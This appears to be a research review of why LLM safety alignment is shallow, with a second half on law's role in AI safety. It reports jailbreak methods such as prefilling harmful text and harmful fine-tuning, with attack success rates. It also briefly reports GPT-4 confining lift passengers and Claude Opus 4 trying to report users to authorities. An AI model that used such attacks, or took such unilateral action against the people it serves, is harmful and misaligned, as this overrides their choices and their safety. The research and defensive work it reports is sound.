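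Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that depth is the wrong goal for safety alignment. They let a model begin to refuse, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point, and had the model continue. The attack succeeded on more than 75% of requests for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2.

They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways. The first used plain refusals, the second used the Princeton group's recovery method, and the third taught the model to recover from harmful text anywhere in a refusal. For the third, they tried 32 positions in each refusal and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue harmfully. The table shows the attack success rates (%) with 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

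| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from a bad start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from any position | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Recovery training only partly protected against the new attack. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Princeton method, because Lyu and colleagues always used 50-token openings, while the original training varied the length. Their own method also did worse against ordinary prefilling on Gemma 2, where 25-token prefills succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% against the Princeton method. Still, the results show that a model can begin with a long refusal and remain easy to redirect. Mittal told Princeton Engineering that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

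### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

The second repair is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. It limits how far training can change the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues multiply the gradient from each token in the training data by a weight:

*w* = 2*σ*(*β*Δ), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*).

Δ is the logarithm of the original safety-trained model's probability for the token, minus the logarithm of the new model's probability. The constant *β* sets how strictly to hold the new model to the original. The two models are identical at the start of training, so Δ is 0 and the weight *w* is 1. As training makes the token more probable, Δ becomes negative and *w* shrinks.

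Suppose Δ is −1, which means the new model gives the token about 2.7 times its original probability. With *β* = 2, the weight is 2*σ*(−2), or about 0.24, so the token has about a quarter of its normal influence on training. With *β* = 0.1, the weight is about 0.95 and training continues almost as normal. The researchers set *β* to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

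On Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained fine-tuning cut the attack success rate after training on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. With the obedience data from the 2023 experiments, expanded to 100 examples, the rate fell from 79.5% to 8.1%. The main drawback was that the model lost about a quarter of its gain in maths. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K raised its accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%. Gemma showed no such loss.

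Varying *β* gave some of the best evidence for the thesis. With a weak constraint on every token (*β* = 0.1), harmful fine-tuning succeeded 86.2% of the time. A strict constraint on every token (*β* = 2) cut that to 0.5%, but the model's accuracy after training on GSM8K fell to 2.1%. Tightly constraining only the first five tokens preserved most of the model's safety and still let it learn most of the task.

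The method also relies on a warm-up, in which the first ten updates are smaller than usual. Without it, the success rate was 29.1% for the harmful examples and 69.6% for the obedience data. For the conversation summaries, ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up brought the rate down to 3.8%, close to the full method's 3.2%. An honest customer may therefore get much of the benefit from the warm-up alone. Neither measure protects against someone who has downloaded the weights.

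### Theories of why safety training is brittle

Lyu and colleagues trace shallow alignment to the way language models learn. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, the error signal on its raw score for that token has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.9 at *p* = 0.1 but only 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. A base model assigns low probability to the opening of a refusal but can predict much of what follows, so the error signal is largest at the start. They prove that alignment stays shallow if the later probabilities are close to 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, these probabilities rose quickly but settled at around 0.5, where the signal is still substantial, so the theory probably explains only part of the effect.

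Bach and colleagues also argue that the training signal weakens over the course of an answer, but they attribute this to early tokens influencing every later prediction, while a late token contributes mainly to its own. They trained models to give less weight to the tokens that the base model still favoured. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced the success rate of attacks using optimised text from 51.0% to 0.4%, compared with 1.6% for the Princeton recovery method. The Princeton method did much better here than in its original paper, but results for the unrepaired model varied so widely between runs that the two experiments are hard to compare.

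Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found that the order of training examples matters a good deal. They started with models whose safety training others had removed, and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, moving from easy pairs to hard ones in stages. Compared with the same data in random order, this cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama 3. It also made harmful tokens much less probable between the 20th and 100th positions, even though the training data included no examples of recovery from a bad start. These results suggest that shallow alignment is not caused entirely by how models learn from sequences. It seems to be a strong tendency of standard training that developers can partly overcome.

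A separate Princeton team, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), explains the damage from harmless fine-tuning differently in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They treat the weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, where safety is sensitive to movement in only a few directions. Training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights in other directions, but can later turn them towards the sensitive ones. Under the team's assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time *t*. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as *t*⁴, a rate at which doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

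The proof covers only the early part of training, under conditions that may not hold for every task. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but measuring the bending itself would have taken too much computation. They also scored how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score distinguished most of the damaging datasets from the safe ones. However, it missed the damaging Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected, and it was unreliable for LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights.

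The two Princeton explanations differ on how the damage begins. Springer and colleagues describe a task that does not affect safety at first, while Qi and colleagues found large gradients at the opening tokens from the first update. The warm-up result favours Qi and colleagues' explanation, at least for conversation summaries, because smaller early updates prevented most of the damage even though training then continued as usual.

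### Evidence from the weights

Another way to study safety training is to remove weights and see which behaviour disappears, a method called pruning. Boyi Wei and colleagues, including Qi, Mittal and Henderson, did this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) and found that refusals depend on a small part of the model. According to a summary by Springer and colleagues, removing about 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, made safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had little effect.

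Wei and Henderson then joined a study led from Harvard that looked for the opposite kind of weight. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for weights that help a model write harmful answers. They gave each weight *W* the score

*W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*,

where *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the harmful answer less probable. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

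Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers. The pruned models went back to refusing even after a harmful opening. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions. Removing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend on some of the same weights.

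After pruning, the models mostly kept their general abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused some harmless questions about money. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. Some of the restored answers looked like harmful instructions but lacked usable detail.

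These results suggest that safety training changes more than the opening words. If it changed only those, the weights that produce the rest of a harmful answer should be organised much as in the base model. But Orgad and colleagues generally could not suppress harmful answers in base models without losing general ability, while in the safety-trained versions harmful answers and general ability were much easier to separate. In OLMo 3, an open model with published copies from each stage of training, a separation that did not depend on refusal appeared when developers began training on preferred and rejected answers. That stage may have changed other things too, so the link to safety training is not certain.

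This is compatible with the KL divergence results. KL divergence compares what two models are likely to write, and two models can write similar text even if their weights produce it differently. Safety training can therefore have a shallow effect on answers and still reorganise the model internally.

### Models that reason before answering

The original evidence comes from Llama 2 and the first Gemma models, which start their answers immediately. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, which might let them detect a harmful request before answering.

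Zhang and colleagues included two reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Gpt-oss normally refused nearly all AdvBench requests, but it refused fewer than 10% when 25 harmful tokens were prefilled. Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted short prefills better than most models, refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens. Shallow alignment was therefore still a problem in 2025. However, the harmful text came directly after the request, so the reasoning models apparently had no chance to reason first. The test shows that their answers are poorly protected once they have started, but it doesn't show how much reasoning helps in normal use.

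The same study found that models retain much information about harm deep into an answer. Chat models use a special marker to show where the assistant's turn begins. When Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95% of requests, even after 500 harmful tokens. The method worked less well on the DeepSeek-based model, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the marker still caught nearly all the harmful answers. Safety training had not taught the model to use this information to stop.

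## What can law contribute to the safety of language models?

Law can give companies reasons to maintain a model's safeguards, protect the people who test those safeguards, and supply methods for writing clearer rules. Peter Henderson has worked on all three with legal and technical colleagues. Most of this work is legal analysis and proposals for reform, largely about the United States. The main exception, a study of how models interpret written rules, includes experiments.

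### Who is liable when fine-tuning removes the safeguards?

When a fine-tuned model causes harm, there may be nobody who is legally liable, at least under US law as it stood in 2023. Qi and colleagues raised this problem alongside their fine-tuning experiments. If a customer's fine-tuning removes a developer's safeguards, by accident or on purpose, it may break the causal link between the developer and any later harm. This assumes that the original model could not have done the same harm. Jailbreaks weaken that assumption, since a determined user might have got the same answer without any fine-tuning.

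Their example is an education company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for school pupils. The company trusts the original safety training and does not check whether it still works after fine-tuning. Suppose a pupil then asks about self-harm, gets encouragement that the original model would have refused to give, and is injured. The family might sue both the company and the developer.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, set out the questions a court would face, starting with immunity. Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covers only information that someone else provided. An AI tutor that composes its own answers probably falls outside it, while one that only quotes web pages might be covered. Safety training can weaken a claim to immunity, because a company whose staff write example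 answers looks more like the author of the model's output.

Without immunity, the case would probably depend on whether the defendants were negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. The education company is the more obvious defendant, since it altered the model, offered it to children and could have tested it first. The developer could argue that the fine-tuning was a superseding cause, a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier party of responsibility. Henderson and colleagues think this argument gets stronger the more a third party modifies the system. The family could reply that the developer should have taken precautions against such changes. The 2023 experiments would probably help the family, because a developer that has sold fine-tuning since then would struggle to argue that the damage was unforeseeable.

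Both defendants could also argue that the harm came from words. US courts rarely impose liability for that, and they rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that depicted a deadly species as edible. Many claims about speech depend on the defendant's state of mind. One court allowed a suit over a manual for contract killers, but only after the publisher had conceded that it intended to help murderers. A model has no intentions, and its developer seldom knows what it will write in a particular conversation. Intent would be easier to prove against someone who deliberately fine-tuned a model to cause harm.

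These rules can discourage safety work, since a company that corrects harmful answers may lose its immunity and create evidence that it knew about the problem. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and strict liability, which would make companies pay regardless of fault. For false statements about people, they would ignore the developer's state of mind and ask whether it had used standard practices to reduce the risk. A safe harbour would protect companies from liability if they followed recognised best practices.

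The main objection is that nobody yet knows which practices are good enough. Weil and Arnold, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a draft policy report for California, call safe harbours that limit ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the scale of AI risks is uncertain and robust remedies are lacking. The failures in the Princeton group's durability study support this worry for open-weight models.

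Qi and colleagues also suggest using licences. A developer could require customers to run specified safety checks before releasing a fine-tuned model, or to mix safety examples into their training data. They accept that such terms are hard to enforce against someone acting in bad faith. They warn legislators that a licensing scheme that tests models only before release would miss any changes customers make afterwards.

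In October 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The family in the tutoring case would still have to answer the argument that the education company, not the developer, caused the harm.

### May outsiders test a company's models?

The group's experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo depended on access to OpenAI's service, and OpenAI supplied research credits. In early 2024, the terms of service of most leading AI companies prohibited attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so researchers without a company's goodwill risked losing their accounts or being sued.

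*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), which Henderson wrote with 22 co-authors, proposes a remedy for the account suspensions and lawsuits that researchers risk when they test AI models. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Lawsuits were a less immediate threat, but two federal laws made them possible. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows suits over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits over bypassing the technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far either law applies to jailbreaks, but OpenAI had argued, in its defence against a copyright suit, that the *New York Times* had hacked its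 model by testing it.

The proposal asks companies for two voluntary commitments. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers and waive any terms of service that forbid their work. Under the technical one, it would arrange independent review of requests for access, offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, and try not to penalise researchers' accounts. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid violating anyone's privacy or disrupting the service. The protection would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy prohibits, including jailbreaks and hate speech. Existing safe harbours mostly covered research into traditional security problems, such as account break-ins.

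One worry is that malicious users would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone whose conduct broke the rules would lose protection. This works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, but a company has to decide quickly whether to block an account. A malicious user may have what they want before an appeal begins. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for research on Meta's social media data.

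Their evidence that company rules deter research comes mostly from informal discussions with each other and with colleagues. They acknowledge that these discussions leave out people who were deterred altogether, so the extent of the problem is uncertain.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. When the proposal appeared in March 2024, Meta and Anthropic still reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company's promise also cannot prevent a criminal prosecution, for example over illegal images that a tester has caused a model to produce. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues want governments to offer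 similar protection for AI testing.

### How should rules for AI be worded and read?

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model uses a list of principles written by developers to criticise and compare answers, and its judgments guide training. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that vague principles make these judgments inconsistent.

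Nadeem, He and colleagues illustrate the problem of ambiguous rules with GPT-4 in the role of a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. When told that time had passed, it let them out because confinement now risked doing more harm than good. A summary of the work, *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, suggests that a similar ambiguity may explain why Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities. One of Anthropic's principles favours answers that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". But the full paper notes that a causal link is hard to establish.

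US law deals with vague rules partly by having legislatures and agencies rewrite them, and partly through conventions for how judges should read them. He, Nadeem and colleagues tested a version of each. They measured disagreement among a set of judges as

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of judges that reach verdict *y*. When the only verdicts are that an answer complies with a rule or does not, *D* is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they split evenly. Five judges who split four to one give about 0.72.

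The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution and had five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers should show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the figure was over 85%.

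They then took the five most disputed rules and told all the models to interpret them using the same strategy, one of 12 adapted from law, such as sticking closely to the text or following the rule's broader purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no strategy. The best strategy varied from rule to rule, and some barely helped. Less disputed rules have less disagreement to remove, so the benefit across a whole constitution may be smaller.

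For the rewriting experiment, Qwen2.5-32B alone judged each conversation 12 times, once under each strategy. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, the researchers repeatedly kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text. The table paraphrases the five rules they worked on and gives the average disagreement over 5,000 conversations not used for the rewriting.

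| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
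| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for these revisions. Yet the first three rules changed from requirements to prohibitions. A recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so the new rule is easier to apply partly because it demands less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's author intended, and that lawmakers sometimes leave rules vague for good reasons. They also did not train a model on the revised rules, so the study does not show that clearer wording makes a model behave better.

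### Should AI systems follow the law?

That study borrows lawyers' methods for reading rules. Henderson and 16 co-authors would also use the law itself as a standard for AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. For instance, a system that markets a product would avoid fraudulent claims whether or not fraud law applies to the system.

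Legal concepts could also guide a system when its instructions are incomplete. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, imagines asking ChatGPT to book the best hotel in a town. The law on agents who act for other people would require loyalty to the customer, so the system should not choose a worse room that earns its developer a higher commission.

The main argument for this approach is legitimacy, because laws in a democracy ideally come from an open and accountable process, whereas companies write most of the current rules for their models with little public scrutiny. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a minimum that other safety methods would add to. They leave open difficult questions, such as which country's law applies when the user, the developer and the servers are in different places.

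Boeglin, who also worked on the survey, expects critics to object that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and designed for humans. The objection that law is flawed is strongest outside democracies, where the argument from legitimacy fails and obeying the law could mean helping a government persecute people. Law's design for humans is a problem even in democracies, because many crimes depend on intent. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley had already called the search for an AI system's state of mind "largely fruitless". Recent laws in California and New York refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, but someone applying that test still has to decide what takes the place of intent. There is also a practical difficulty, since models disagreed about one-sentence rules in the experiments with Anthropic's rules and may well disagree about statutes,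 although statutes come with definitions and past rulings that could help.

### Can nuclear secrecy law restrict safety testing?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a student working from public sources. It is a crime to share that information with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. In 1979 a federal court temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author, Howard Morland, had pieced together from public information. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows how a judge might apply the Act.

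Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that a model's answers could be secret in the same way. If someone can extract weapons information from an open-weight model, the weights might be secret too. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. These are predictions about how courts would read a law written long before language models existed.

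Their analysis implies a legal risk for testers, although they do not argue that testing is illegal. Testing whether a model can reveal nuclear secrets requires trying to obtain them, and a successful test may produce information that is already classified. A tester who reports only to the government has little reason to expect any injury to the country. Publishing the evidence would be much riskier, and a company's safe harbour would not protect the tester from prosecution.

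Large companies can avoid some of this difficulty by working with the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested whether Anthropic's Claude would share sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency and Anthropic later built a classifier that identified harmful nuclear conversations with 96% accuracy in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Zhang and Henderson want clear thresholds and an official evaluation process that smaller developers can also use.

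The ATOMIC Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would meet only part of that request. It would set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced models for nuclear risks, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). It would apply only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, which leaves out the smaller companies that Zhang and Henderson were worried about.

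The Atomic Energy Act may also limit what states can do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that never became law but would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law may override the nuclear part of such a bill, because the Act already governs nuclear information and has no clause preserving state powers. This argument does not extend to chemical and biological weapons. Zhang and Henderson would prefer a single federal policy to state rules that courts might strike down.

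Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that models have such secrets to reveal. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports Khlaaf's view that a classifier guarding nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them in training. The *Progressive* case partly answers this objection, since Morland needed no classified documents. Neither did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 and whose work the government then classified.

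These cases also lead Zhang and Henderson to question whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on the steps between knowing how to build a weapon and having one. In the 1970s, Phillips similarly argued that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.
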